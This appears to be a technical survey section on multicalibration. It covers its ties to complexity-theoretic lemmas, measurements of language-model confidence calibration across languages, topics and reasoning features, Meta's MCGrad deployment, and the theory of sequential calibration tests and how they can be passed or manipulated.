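The *regularity lemma* of Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, a 2009 result in complexity theory, anticipated multiaccuracy. It guarantees a predictor that passes every no-access test up to a given size. Multicalibration gives a stronger lemma, which *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) uses to strengthen several classic theorems.

One of them is Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. If every small program gets a yes/no function wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, the lemma guarantees a large set of inputs, the *hardcore set*, on which small programs do hardly better than tossing a coin. The 2009 regularity lemma yields a hardcore set containing a fraction δ of the inputs, but the best possible fraction is 2δ.

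The thousand questions show where the factor of two comes from. If the language isn't recorded, no test can improve on the subject predictor. The best guess is then that every answer is right, which is wrong for 50 medical and 250 legal answers, so δ is 30%. The hardcore set consists of all 500 legal answers, the 50 wrong medical answers and 50 right medical answers picked at random. These 600 answers are 60% of the total, which is twice δ. Half of them are right, and no test can distinguish those from the wrong ones. The construction works on each level set separately, so it needs forecasts that are reliable within level sets. It gives a local hardcore set in each level set as well as one large set overall. Casacuberta and colleagues showed that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for the large set.

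Multicalibration also helps determine how many samples an efficient test needs to tell two distributions apart. The test that the subject predictor failed had an advantage of 0.05 on a single case. The standard argument replaces real outcomes with simulated ones, one case at a time, and bounds the advantage from k cases at k times the best single-case advantage. This bound would allow near certainty after 20 cases, but distinguishing a 40% acceptance rate from a 35% one takes several hundred.

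In *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions Through Multicalibration*, Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan determine how many samples an efficient test needs to tell any two distributions apart. They replace each distribution with a stand-in that efficient tests can't distinguish from the original. The test then needs about 1/H² samples, where H is the Hellinger distance between the two stand-ins, a standard measure of how different they are. A multicalibrated predictor divides the possible samples into level sets, and the two stand-ins are identical within each level set, so the test only has to use which level set each sample falls in. For k samples, this test is larger than the tests that can't distinguish the stand-ins from the originals, by a factor of about k/ε⁶. Dwork and Tankala reduce the factor to about k/ε² using calibrated multiaccuracy, and they remove the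 gap in size altogether using predictors that pass tests larger than the predictors themselves.

The same ideas apply to networks. Szemerédi's regularity lemma guarantees that any large, dense network can be divided into a small number of parts so that links between most pairs of parts look random. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* treats the links as outcomes to predict and shows that such a division corresponds to a strictly multicalibrated predictor. Multiaccuracy corresponds to a weaker lemma by Frieze and Kannan, and a standard between multiaccuracy and strict multicalibration leads to a new kind of regularity.

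Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, ask which properties of an unknown yes/no function one can check efficiently from a small random sample. If the sample size doesn't grow with the length of the inputs, the properties one can check are essentially those that depend only on the function's average in each part of some easily computed division of the inputs.

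## Multicalibration measured on language models and in production

A language model's confidence can be nearly right on average but far off for particular languages, subjects or types of question. In most experiments, correcting the confidence group by group makes it more accurate. Researchers disagree about how much of that improvement would also come from ordinary calibration, which ignores groups.

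### Errors by language and type of question

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models on multiple-choice questions that humans had translated into many languages. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. On a 15-language version of MMLU, LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6 points in English and averaged 23.1 points in the other languages, ranging from 8.2 in Yoruba to 41.9 in Chinese.

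An average over mostly English questions would hide this. If 90% of questions were in English and the rest were spread evenly over the other languages, the overall ECE would be at most 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 23.1, or about 6.5 points.

Not every model has such a gap. Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages, had an ECE of 12.1 points in English and 13.7 elsewhere. Its predecessor Qwen2.5, trained on 29 languages, had a gap of 5.5 points, which suggests that broader training data helps. Olmo3 was slightly worse calibrated in English than in other languages. Models also erred in different directions. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model built for multilingual use, was overconfident in every language.

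Calibration errors also differ by type of question among models available in 2026. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four types: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones, so these errors would partly cancel in an overall average. With 50 questions of each type, chance alone can easily shift measured accuracy by 7 points, so only the large gaps mean much.

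Some stronger models may be more evenly calibrated across subject areas. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models describe the likelihood of an event in words. The subject area changed most models' calibration, in no consistent direction, but had little effect on GPT-5.4, which also had by far the best score.

A model can still make large errors on a new type of question. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a frontier model for its chance of resolving each of 87 mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of the conjectures. The ECE of 51.3 points is about the same as the gap between those two figures, so almost all of the error is overconfidence, and a check of average calibration on the conjectures alone is enough to find it. But the 87 conjectures would add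 less than half a point to the overall ECE if they were mixed with 10,000 routine questions.

### Correcting hallucination scores

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* was the first work to use multicalibration to estimate whether a language model's answer is a hallucination. It covered four open models and six question-answering benchmarks. To get a starting score, it asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct and compared the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False". It formed groups by clustering the questions by meaning and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it required high-school knowledge.

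The next table shows the typical error in some MMLU subjects, averaged over the four models. The figures are square roots of the reported average squared errors, in percentage points. The curve is a two-parameter form of *Platt scaling*, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities. The multicalibrated version used groups from the yes-or-no questions, not the MMLU subjects.

| Subject | Uncorrected | Ordinary calibration, in bins | Ordinary calibration, with a curve | Multicalibration |
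|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 42 | 27 | 15 | 14 |
| Law | 36 | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Medicine | 25 | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| Religion | 30 | 18 | 26 | 25 |
| History | 15 | 15 | 16 | 14 |

Ordinary calibration can leave large errors within a subject. The binned method, for example, removed almost none of the error in medicine. But the simple curve did nearly as well as multicalibration in all five subjects, and the Brier scores were also close. On MMLU, the curve lowered the Brier score from 0.305 to 0.228, almost matching the 0.225 given earlier for patching with the remedies against overfitting. Multicalibration did not beat the curve by more than 0.005 on any of the six benchmarks. Multiaccuracy alone gave 0.224 on MMLU.

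Almost all of the improvement in that first study came from calibrating the scores overall. Calibrating them within groups added little, perhaps because the groups were defined by the question rather than by how the model arrived at its answer.

### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues added that information in October 2026. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on four benchmarks. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, while TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short answers. The starting score again came from a separate "True" or "False" prompt, which showed the model its answer but not its reasoning.

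There were two families of groups, one based on the topics of the questions and the other on the reasoning. Clustering the questions by meaning gave between 27 and 42 overlapping topic groups per benchmark. For the reasoning groups, a larger model, Gemma4-31B, answered ten yes-or-no questions about the text without seeing the original question or the correct answer. Four of these were whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty (yes in 7,723 of the 14,609 test cases), treats at least two answers as plausible (6,566), revises an earlier claim (3,940) or checks a step independently (2,414).

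They then ran the greedy patching algorithm on the same starting scores with different groups. The table gives the Brier scores on questions not used for fitting. The first row, calculated from the model's accuracy on each benchmark, is the score a forecaster would get by stating that accuracy for every question.

| Condition | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
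| Uncorrected score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary calibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

The uncorrected scores are worse than predicting the base rate on all four benchmarks. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, ordinary calibration barely improves on the base rate, so the starting score contained almost no information about which answers were right, and nearly all the useful information came from the groups. The gain from adding reasoning groups is clear on three benchmarks. On PopQA, the gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of either score, but the comparison is more reliable than this suggests because both conditions used the same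 questions.

An example from computer security shows what grouping by topic misses. After correction by topic, the predictor gave 87 MMLU answers on this topic a confidence between 70% and 80%. Their average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% were right, so the predictor looked well calibrated.

| Reasoning | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats several answers as plausible | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
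| Does not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

A user would see about 76% for both kinds of answer, although half of one kind were wrong and fewer than one in ten of the other. Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, but the 41-point difference in error rates is more than four times its standard error, even with so few answers.

### Why reasoning groups also help by topic

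Correcting with the reasoning groups alone also reduced the calibration errors within topics, even though the algorithm had no access to the topics. On MMLU-Pro, the average squared error within a topic was 0.027 after ordinary calibration, 0.018 with reasoning groups and 0.015 with topic groups.

Fedorova and colleagues trace this to errors that the topics share. They looked at answers with an initial confidence above 90% in six MMLU topics, from nutrition to applied ethics. In all six, ordinary calibration left the confidence too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't.

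Suppose a predictor states 80% confidence in every answer, but answers with hesitant reasoning are right 60% of the time and all others are right 90% of the time. If half the answers in a topic have hesitant reasoning, 75% of them will be right, and if a tenth do, 87% will be right. Each topic has a calibration error only because of its mix of hesitant and confident reasoning, so forecasting 60% for the hesitant answers and 90% for the others removes the error in both topics.

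This works only to the extent that the topics differ in that mix and not in other ways. On PopQA, where Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of the questions correctly, the worst topic had an average squared error of 0.436 after ordinary calibration. Reasoning groups reduced it to 0.192, and topic groups to 0.090. Anyone who needs a guarantee on a particular topic therefore still needs topic groups.

The method needs only a stable statistical link between features of the text and errors in the score, so the written reasoning doesn't have to be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Even crude features have such a link. Groups based on the length of the reasoning and on counts of words such as "perhaps" and "however", combined with topics, gave 0.118 on MMLU and 0.148 on MMLU-Pro, so about half or more of the gain needed no second model.

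One could instead show the reasoning to the model that produces the starting score. Fedorova and colleagues argue correctly that this score would need to be calibrated by topic again. However, they never varied the starting score, so their results show that the reasoning is informative but not that groups are the best way to use it.

Another experiment applied the method to safety, using Qwen3-8B to judge whether stored responses from the BeaverTails dataset were unsafe. Adding the ten reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five more questions written for this task, such as whether the reasoning describes a concrete way to cause harm, lowered it to 0.102. Detecting doubtful safety judgements evidently takes different questions from detecting doubtful exam answers.

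### MCGrad at Meta

Writing such questions takes judgement, and Tax and colleagues report that many engineers at Meta struggled to define groups. With MCGrad, engineers only have to choose features, such as age and country, and its decision trees find the groups. MCGrad stops when another round would raise the error on held-out data. If the first round would raise that error, MCGrad leaves the original predictor unchanged.

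MCGrad is also fast enough for live use. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original patching algorithm. Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions per second.

On one Meta platform, Tax and colleagues ran live A/B tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling. For 24 of them, the version with MCGrad did significantly better and replaced the existing model. On a second platform, they compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods. They report *log loss*, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

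| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 120 | 65 |
| Models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Models with lower ECE | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Median change in ECE | −54% | −58% |
| Change in ECE exceeded by the worst tenth | +8% | +26% |

Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and found mostly mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as drawing the training and test sets from different populations.

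These are the largest deployment results for any multicalibration method, but they don't measure multicalibration. ECE and log loss are averages over all cases, so the table doesn't show whether errors within groups fell. The models on the second platform had no calibration step before, so ordinary calibration might have produced much of the drop in ECE. The 27 live tests are stronger evidence because the competing models were already calibrated. But MCGrad could use features that Platt scaling ignores, and any additional training on those features might have produced some of its advantage.

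Tax and colleagues measured group errors on 11 public datasets, mostly from the US census, with logistic regression as the original predictor. On a large, automatically generated collection of groups, MCGrad cut the multicalibration error by 56% on average, and the original patching algorithm cut it by 1%. *Isotonic regression*, an ordinary calibration method that fits a never-decreasing function from scores to probabilities, cut it by 10%. MCGrad's lead was smaller on a short list of groups specified in advance, where it cut the error by 54%, compared with 51% for a rival tree-based method that received the list.

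### Is the correction needed?

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* reached a much more sceptical conclusion in 2024. It tested multicalibration algorithms in more than 45,000 runs on five tabular datasets (on subjects such as income and credit), two image datasets and two text datasets. The models ranged from decision trees to DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify text. None of them generated answers, and the largest had about 90 million parameters.

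The main finding was that models calibrated on average tend to be calibrated within groups too, at least on tabular data. The table shows the error in the worst of 10 to 20 groups, in percentage points, for four of the models. The third column gives the result from the better of two multicalibration algorithms.

| Model and data | Uncorrected | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
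| Neural network, medical visits | 8.6 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Support vector machine, medical visits | 18.6 | 10.4 | 21.8 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| ResNet, product reviews | 9.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

For the neural network, the differences were within the variation between runs. The support vector machine, which was badly calibrated to begin with, improved a lot with multicalibration. On the text datasets, each method performed best once. Multicalibration could also reduce accuracy, which fell from 86.7% to 84.8% for the ResNet.

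A well-trained model might need no correction because training lowers its average loss. If its forecasts for some recognisable group were consistently too high, lowering them would reduce the loss further, so a flexible model has usually made that change already. This argument doesn't apply to a model's confidence in its own answers. Nobody had trained Qwen3-8B's "True" or "False" score to match how often its answers were right, and the score was badly calibrated. According to the 2024 study, this is the kind of model that needs correcting.

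Tax and colleagues say their results contradict an earlier study's claims that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. Differences in dataset size explain much of the disagreement. MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by only 3% and 4% on the two smallest of their 11 datasets, which had 11,000 and 30,000 cases. The earlier study had used both. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on a dataset with 3.2 million cases, while the largest tabular dataset in the earlier study had about 200,000.

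Later work on language models mostly supports correction. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies MCGrad to language models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges tend to favour an answer because of its position or length, or because a model from their own family wrote it. Each bias is a calibration error on a group of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is longer. The method gives MCGrad the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, but not the groups.

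The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, and the tests used five collections of human preferences. The corrected judge had lower group errors than a judge with ordinary calibration in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. The median reduction in group error was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The largest gains were again on the largest datasets.

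The evidence suggests that the benefit of multicalibration depends on the predictor, the amount of data and the choice of groups. A predictor trained directly on the outcome, with a modest amount of data, may gain nothing from it. A language model's confidence should at least receive ordinary calibration, which takes little compute and produced most of the improvement in the first hallucination study. Multicalibration is worth adding when there are many labelled cases and the groups contain information that the score lacks, as the reasoning groups did for Qwen3-8B.

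### Labels, transfer and the choice of groups

All these methods need cases with known outcomes from the domain where people will use the predictor. Exam questions come with an answer key, but open-ended advice needs a grader, and Fedorova and colleagues warn that a language model in that role may not match human standards. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* adds that its guarantees don't cover prompts written to cause errors, because such prompts don't resemble the graded ones.

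Fedorova and colleagues tested how the corrections perform when the domain changes by fitting them on one benchmark and applying them to another, for all twelve ordered pairs of benchmarks. The table gives the Brier scores for four of these pairs.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Uncorrected | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both | Both, fitted on the test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
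| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.112 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.109 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 0.109 |

A correction learned on one benchmark loses little when applied to a similar one, but between PopQA and MMLU, correcting by topic does more harm than good. Qwen3-8B gets 21% of PopQA answers right and 83% of MMLU answers, so a correction learned on PopQA lowers confidence on MMLU, where most answers are right. Reasoning groups transferred better than topic groups in every direction, presumably because hesitation is a sign of error on both benchmarks, whereas a PopQA topic may have no counterpart in MMLU. Even with reasoning groups, the correction from PopQA left MMLU scores slightly worse than no correction and much worse than the 0.139 obtained by stating the base rate.

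A language model in general use constantly receives new kinds of questions. A developer could regularly grade a sample of recent answers and refit the correction, but until then the model's stated probabilities may be badly wrong with no outward sign. Tax and colleagues also warn that MCGrad can make a predictor worse if the population changes after fitting.

The experimenter's choice of groups matters even when a program searches for them. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* proves that correction protects a group if the program's features capture either who belongs to it or the pattern of the judge's errors. If they capture neither, correction may not help, just as no efficient test could detect the error in the predictor that gave 50% to cases whose outcomes were already certain.

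Labeling the groups explicitly removes this problem. When MCGrad received labels for position, length and model family, the errors fell further on every dataset, with an average reduction of 32% for length. The numerical summary had captured length only partly, even though it is one of the most obvious features of a text. A developer who needs reliable confidence on medical questions should therefore label those questions rather than rely on a search to find them.

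Evidence on the strongest models is also limited. The experiments that applied multicalibration to generative models used open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. For the leading commercial models, comparisons across a few types of question, such as those in *ConfidenceBench*, don't test many overlapping groups at each level of confidence.

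## Whether a forecaster with no knowledge can pass

A forecaster that knows only the base rate can be calibrated by stating it every time, like the earlier answerer that says 70% on all thousand questions. Its errors show up when calibration is checked by subject, but not by language.

A constant forecaster has only one level set, so multicalibration demands no more of it than multiaccuracy does. If it always states c, its error on a group with share μ and base rate b is

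μ·|b − c|.

Multicalibration rules out every constant forecast only if the base rate differs between groups. If 70% of the answers are right in every group, a forecaster that always gives 70% passes, however many groups are checked.

A forecaster needs only two numbers to pass the check on subjects, the accuracy in medicine and the accuracy in law. It needs four to pass the check on every combination of subject and language. A forecaster that couldn't judge any individual answer could pass with a table of those four numbers. It doesn't need the table if it sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

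### Calibration on any sequence

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. The forecaster needs only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, not a theory of the weather.

The forecaster has to randomise. Dawid pointed out in 1985 that an adversary can defeat any forecaster who doesn't, by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every level set is then off by at least 50 percentage points. In the theorem, the adversary may know the forecaster's method and record, but not the result of today's random draw.

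*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) explains that such methods choose each forecast so that its error will tend to go in the opposite direction from past errors. Suppose it rained on 3 more of the 60% days than the forecasts implied, and on 6 fewer of the 70% days. The forecaster now says 60% with probability 2/3 and 70% with probability 1/3. Rain would increase the surplus at 60% but reduce the shortfall at 70%, and a dry day would do the reverse. Weighted by the size of the past errors, the two effects nearly cancel, since 2/3 × 3 = 1/3 × 6. The remainder shrinks as the gap between neighbouring forecasts narrows.

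The forecaster can always find either such a pair of neighbouring values or a value with no accumulated error. Days with a forecast of 0% can't have a shortfall of rain, and days with a forecast of 100% can't have a surplus, so the sign of the accumulated error must change somewhere in between. Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, because the method only repairs the past record.

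*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the subject, presents a less constructive proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature. If Nature had to reveal its odds first, the forecaster could report those odds, rounded to the nearest permitted value, and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster can do equally well without knowing the odds, by randomising. The number of strategies is finite but very large. With only three days and forecasts in steps of 10%, the forecaster has 11⁷, or about 19 million, strategies to randomise over.

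### Many checks at once

A *checking rule* determines whether the next round counts, based on what has happened so far. Examples are "even rounds" and "rounds that follow two dry days". Checking rules are the sequential counterpart of groups.

Lehrer (2001) proved in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* that for any list of checking rules, even an infinite one, there is a forecasting method that passes them all on every sequence. Passing means that if a rule marks infinitely many rounds, the gap on those rounds between the average forecast and the frequency of the outcome shrinks to zero. The method gives each rule a weight that grows with the average error on the rounds it has marked so far and falls with the number of those rounds. It then picks a forecast for which the weighted sum of the new errors can't add to the old ones, whatever the outcome.

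Lehrer's rules may depend on past outcomes and past forecasts but not on the forecast about to be made, so this forecaster doesn't need to randomise. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra removed the restriction in 2003, using a forecaster that does randomise. Their rules can mark, for instance, the even rounds with a forecast between 60% and 70%. This is calibration within groups, so a forecaster with no knowledge can achieve a sequential form of multicalibration. (The section on data gave the rates at which the errors shrink.)

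The list can include every checking rule that a computer could run, but then no computer could run the forecasting method. Even that list omits some rules, because every method that doesn't randomise fails some checking rule on some sequence. The guarantee also applies only to past forecasts and implies nothing about later ones. As Foster and Vohra put it in their survey, a calibrated forecaster who looks back from some distant date will find that the forecasts match the outcomes.

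### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, express checks on forecasts as bets. Before each forecast, a sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. If the forecaster says p and the outcome is y (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), the sceptic wins S(p)·(y − p), so a positive stake is a bet on rain. The forecaster looks for a p at which the stake is zero. If the stake is positive for every p, the forecaster says 100%, and if it is negative for every p, the forecaster says 0%. In all three cases the sceptic can't gain, whether or not it rains.

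One of these options is always available if the stake varies continuously with p, so this forecaster doesn't need to randomise either. Against Dawid's adversary, its forecasts approach 50%. Each level set is still wrong, but a sceptic with continuous stakes can't exploit the difference between 49.99% and 50.01%.

The simplest check compares the average forecast with the overall frequency. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that a forecaster can pass it by repeating the previous outcome. The forecaster starts with 0%, then says 100% after a rainy day and 0% after a dry one. Over T days, the forecasts add up to y₁ + … + y_{T−1} and the outcomes to y₁ + … + y_T. The two averages therefore differ by y_T/T, which is at most 1/T. No method can guarantee an error below 1/(2T).

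But if rainy and dry days alternate, this forecaster is wrong almost every day. A check on even days reveals the error, because on those days it always forecasts a 100% chance of rain and it never rains, or the reverse. A forecaster that knows about this check can keep separate records for even and odd days, repeating the outcome from two days earlier. That works perfectly when rainy and dry days alternate, but fails on a different pattern.

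| Weather (1 = rain) | Forecaster repeats | Days it gets right | Check on all days | Checks on even and odd days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Yesterday | Almost none | Passes | Fails |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Two days ago | Almost all | Passes | Passes |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, … | Two days ago | Almost none | Passes | Passes |

In the last row, a check on the days that follow two dry days would expose the forecaster, because it always rains on those days and the forecast is always 0%. Foster and Vohra use the same weather to show that a constant forecast of 50% passes the checks on even and odd days but fails this one.

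With k overlapping checks, the forecaster can't keep a separate record for each. Write Φ(x, p) for the list of k numbers that says how far each check counts a round with case x and forecast p. On round t, the forecaster computes

S(p) = Σ_{s<t} ⟨Φ(x_t, p), Φ(x_s, p_s)⟩·(y_s − p_s).

If every check either counts a round or ignores it, each past error enters this sum once for every check that counts both its round and today's. The forecaster then chooses p so that (y − p)·S(p) ≤ 0 for either outcome y, as it would against a sceptic with stake S(p).

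This works because the sum of the squares of the k checks' total errors grows by at most k per round. Each round changes the sum by 2(y − p)·S(p), which is never positive, plus at most k. After T rounds the sum is at most kT, so no check has an average error above √(k/T), which is 0.01 for 100 checks and a million rounds.

If none of the checks depends on the forecast, S(p) is the same for every p, and the forecaster can satisfy multiaccuracy even on a hundred groups with forecasts of only 0% or 100%. Checks that do depend on the forecast force it to give probabilities in between.

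Perdomo and Recht prove that such forecasts are outcome indistinguishable, meaning that tests of a certain kind can barely separate the real outcomes from flips of coins with the forecast probabilities. As before, all that matters about a test is the difference w between its values when the outcome is 1 and when it is 0. Suppose w is a weighted combination of the k checks, with weight vector v. Then the test's average on the real outcomes differs from its average on the simulated ones by at most ‖v‖·√(k/T), where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The lemma assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from, so this bound holds even if an adversary chooses each outcome after reading the forecast.

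### What passing proves

One could conclude that passing proves nothing about expertise. A theorem that Sandroni published in 2003, which Foster and Vohra's survey explains, extends this conclusion from calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of rounds and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time. A forecaster who knows only the test can also pass it with at least 95% probability, on every sequence of outcomes. The minimax argument applies again, because whatever the true probabilities are, someone who knew them could pass by reporting them. Keeping the test secret needn't help, since the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of the possible tests.

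A forecaster that starts with no knowledge may have to pick up patterns in order to pass. Suppose the checks consist of a constant, the forecast itself and some features of the case. Perdomo and Recht show that the Brier score of a forecaster that passes these checks exceeds that of the best linear rule based on those features by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. If yesterday's weather is one of the features, the rule "the opposite of yesterday" is linear, and it is perfect if the weather alternates daily. The forecaster's Brier score must therefore approach zero, which requires it to pick up the alternation without being told about it.

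Passing the checks shows that the forecasts missed no pattern in the record that the checks can detect, but not whether the forecaster understood the weather beforehand. For someone who acts on the forecasts, the absence of such patterns is often what matters. Höltgen shows that if forecasts are calibrated on every set of events with the same stakes, a user's expected payoffs add up to the total payoff received. If this holds for two policies, the one with the higher expected total earns more, however the forecasts were produced.

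The value of passing depends on the checks, as the forecaster in the last row of the table shows, and on the pattern continuing. Vovk and colleagues ran a defensive forecaster on 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. They rose again when the ones began, but paused around 50%. Perdomo and Recht conclude that such forecasts are only as good as the baseline they are measured against, and that no algorithm can guarantee a good baseline.

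### Forecasts without feedback

All these strategies rely on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast. If an answerer taking an exam has to state a probability for every answer before it receives any grades, it has no past errors to correct.

In that case, a forecaster with no knowledge can no longer be sure of passing. Suppose it knows nothing about the base rate and its forecasts average q. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is q if every answer is wrong and 1 − q if every answer is right. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, and randomising the forecasts doesn't help.

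To be sure of passing, a forecaster needs labelled cases from the same population. Perdomo and Recht describe how to use them. One runs a defensive forecaster through n labelled cases and saves the rule it would have applied at each step. For each new case, one picks a saved rule at random. With probability 1 − δ, none of N tests then has an error on new cases above

R(n)/n + 2B·√((log(2/δ) + log N)/n),

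where R(n) is the total error that the sequential method allows over n rounds and B is the largest value a test can take. With 100 tests, B = 1, 95% confidence and a million labelled cases, the second term is about 0.006. This forecaster can pass without understanding the questions, but only because a million graded cases supplied the frequencies that the tests look at. The bound also lapses if the population changes, as it did when corrections fitted on PopQA were applied to MMLU.

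An auditor should withhold all grades until every forecast is in, because a forecaster that sees grades along the way could pass partly by balancing its errors. A forecaster could still pass by using a table of base rates learned from earlier data, so the auditor also needs to test groups that such a table doesn't cover.

### Tests that resist gaming

Sandroni's theorem applies to tests that end after a fixed number of rounds, and some tests without that limit resist gaming. *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) constructs one in which the forecaster must submit a complete probability distribution over infinite sequences. For each distribution, the test specifies a set of sequences that is small in a topological sense but has probability 1 under that distribution. The forecaster passes if the real sequence belongs to the set, so someone who knows the true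 distribution is certain to pass.

An ignorant forecaster could try to pass by choosing a distribution at random. To prevent this, the test uses an uncountable set of special sequences. On any of these, a forecaster passes only if the chosen distribution gave that exact sequence a positive probability. However the forecaster randomises, this can happen for only countably many sequences, so the forecaster is certain to fail on all the other special ones. The construction assumes the continuum hypothesis, an axiom about the sizes of infinite sets. Olszewski and Sandroni later found a test that doesn't need it.

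These tests are not practical. Some versions can reject a forecaster after finitely many rounds, but none can accept one in finite time, and Foster and Vohra warn that rejection can take an extremely long time. The tests work because they use a complete distribution, which also specifies what the forecaster would have said on sequences that never occurred. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if a test can use only the forecasts actually made, an ignorant forecaster can again pass it. This result is a further reason to let auditors query a predictor about cases that never arose, although, like the clique theorem, it comes from a very idealised setting.

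Limited computing power also makes the test harder to game. In a test that Fortnow and Vohra published in 2009, the outcomes may encode a large number followed by its factors. The test fails any forecaster who doesn't give the correct factors a high probability when they appear. Running the test takes time proportional to the length of the sequence, but a forecaster who is sure of passing must be able to factor large numbers, and no fast method for that is publicly known. The ignorant forecaster in Sandroni's theorem may therefore need far more computing power than the tester. An auditor could exploit this by asking questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

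### Rival forecasters and calibeating

Comparing two forecasters is easier than judging one. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, Al-Najjar and Weinstein found a simple test that identifies the informed forecaster in a fixed time if one of the two knows the true probabilities. Feinberg and Stewart proposed *cross-calibration*, which checks each forecaster separately on the rounds where a rival gave a particular forecast. On the thousand questions, an answerer that always says 70% would fail on the questions where its rival says 90%.

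An uninformed forecaster who knows the rival's method can still game such a comparison, because the rival is then part of a known test. If neither forecaster is informed, both may pass, so a comparison can show which one is better without showing that the winner knows the truth.

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, argue for testing experts by their Brier score and not by calibration alone. The Brier score is the sum of a miscalibration term and a term for how mixed the outcomes are within each level set (see the first section). A forecaster can always remove the first term by hedging, but an expert who ignores what they know to do so may increase the second.

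*Calibeating* removes the miscalibration and keeps the expertise. It replaces each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the forecaster said the same thing. If 40% of the events that a forecaster called 70% likely have happened so far, the next 70% becomes 40%. For a forecaster who uses m different values, the new Brier score after t rounds exceeds the second term of the old one by at most

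m·(ln t + 1)/t.

The bound holds on any sequence, and the person making the replacements needs no knowledge of the subject. The backwards answerer, which says 40% on medicine and 100% on law, has a Brier score of 0.42, of which 0.25 is miscalibration. If the thousand questions come one at a time, with a grade after each, calibeating reduces the score to at most 0.17 + 0.016, or about 0.19.

The forecaster that repeats yesterday's weather is a more extreme case. When rainy and dry days alternate, its Brier score is close to 1, the worst possible. Yet rain almost always follows a forecast of 0% and never follows a forecast of 100%, so its forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones almost perfectly, and calibeating brings its score close to zero. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated on the same days and scores 0.25, which calibeating can't improve.

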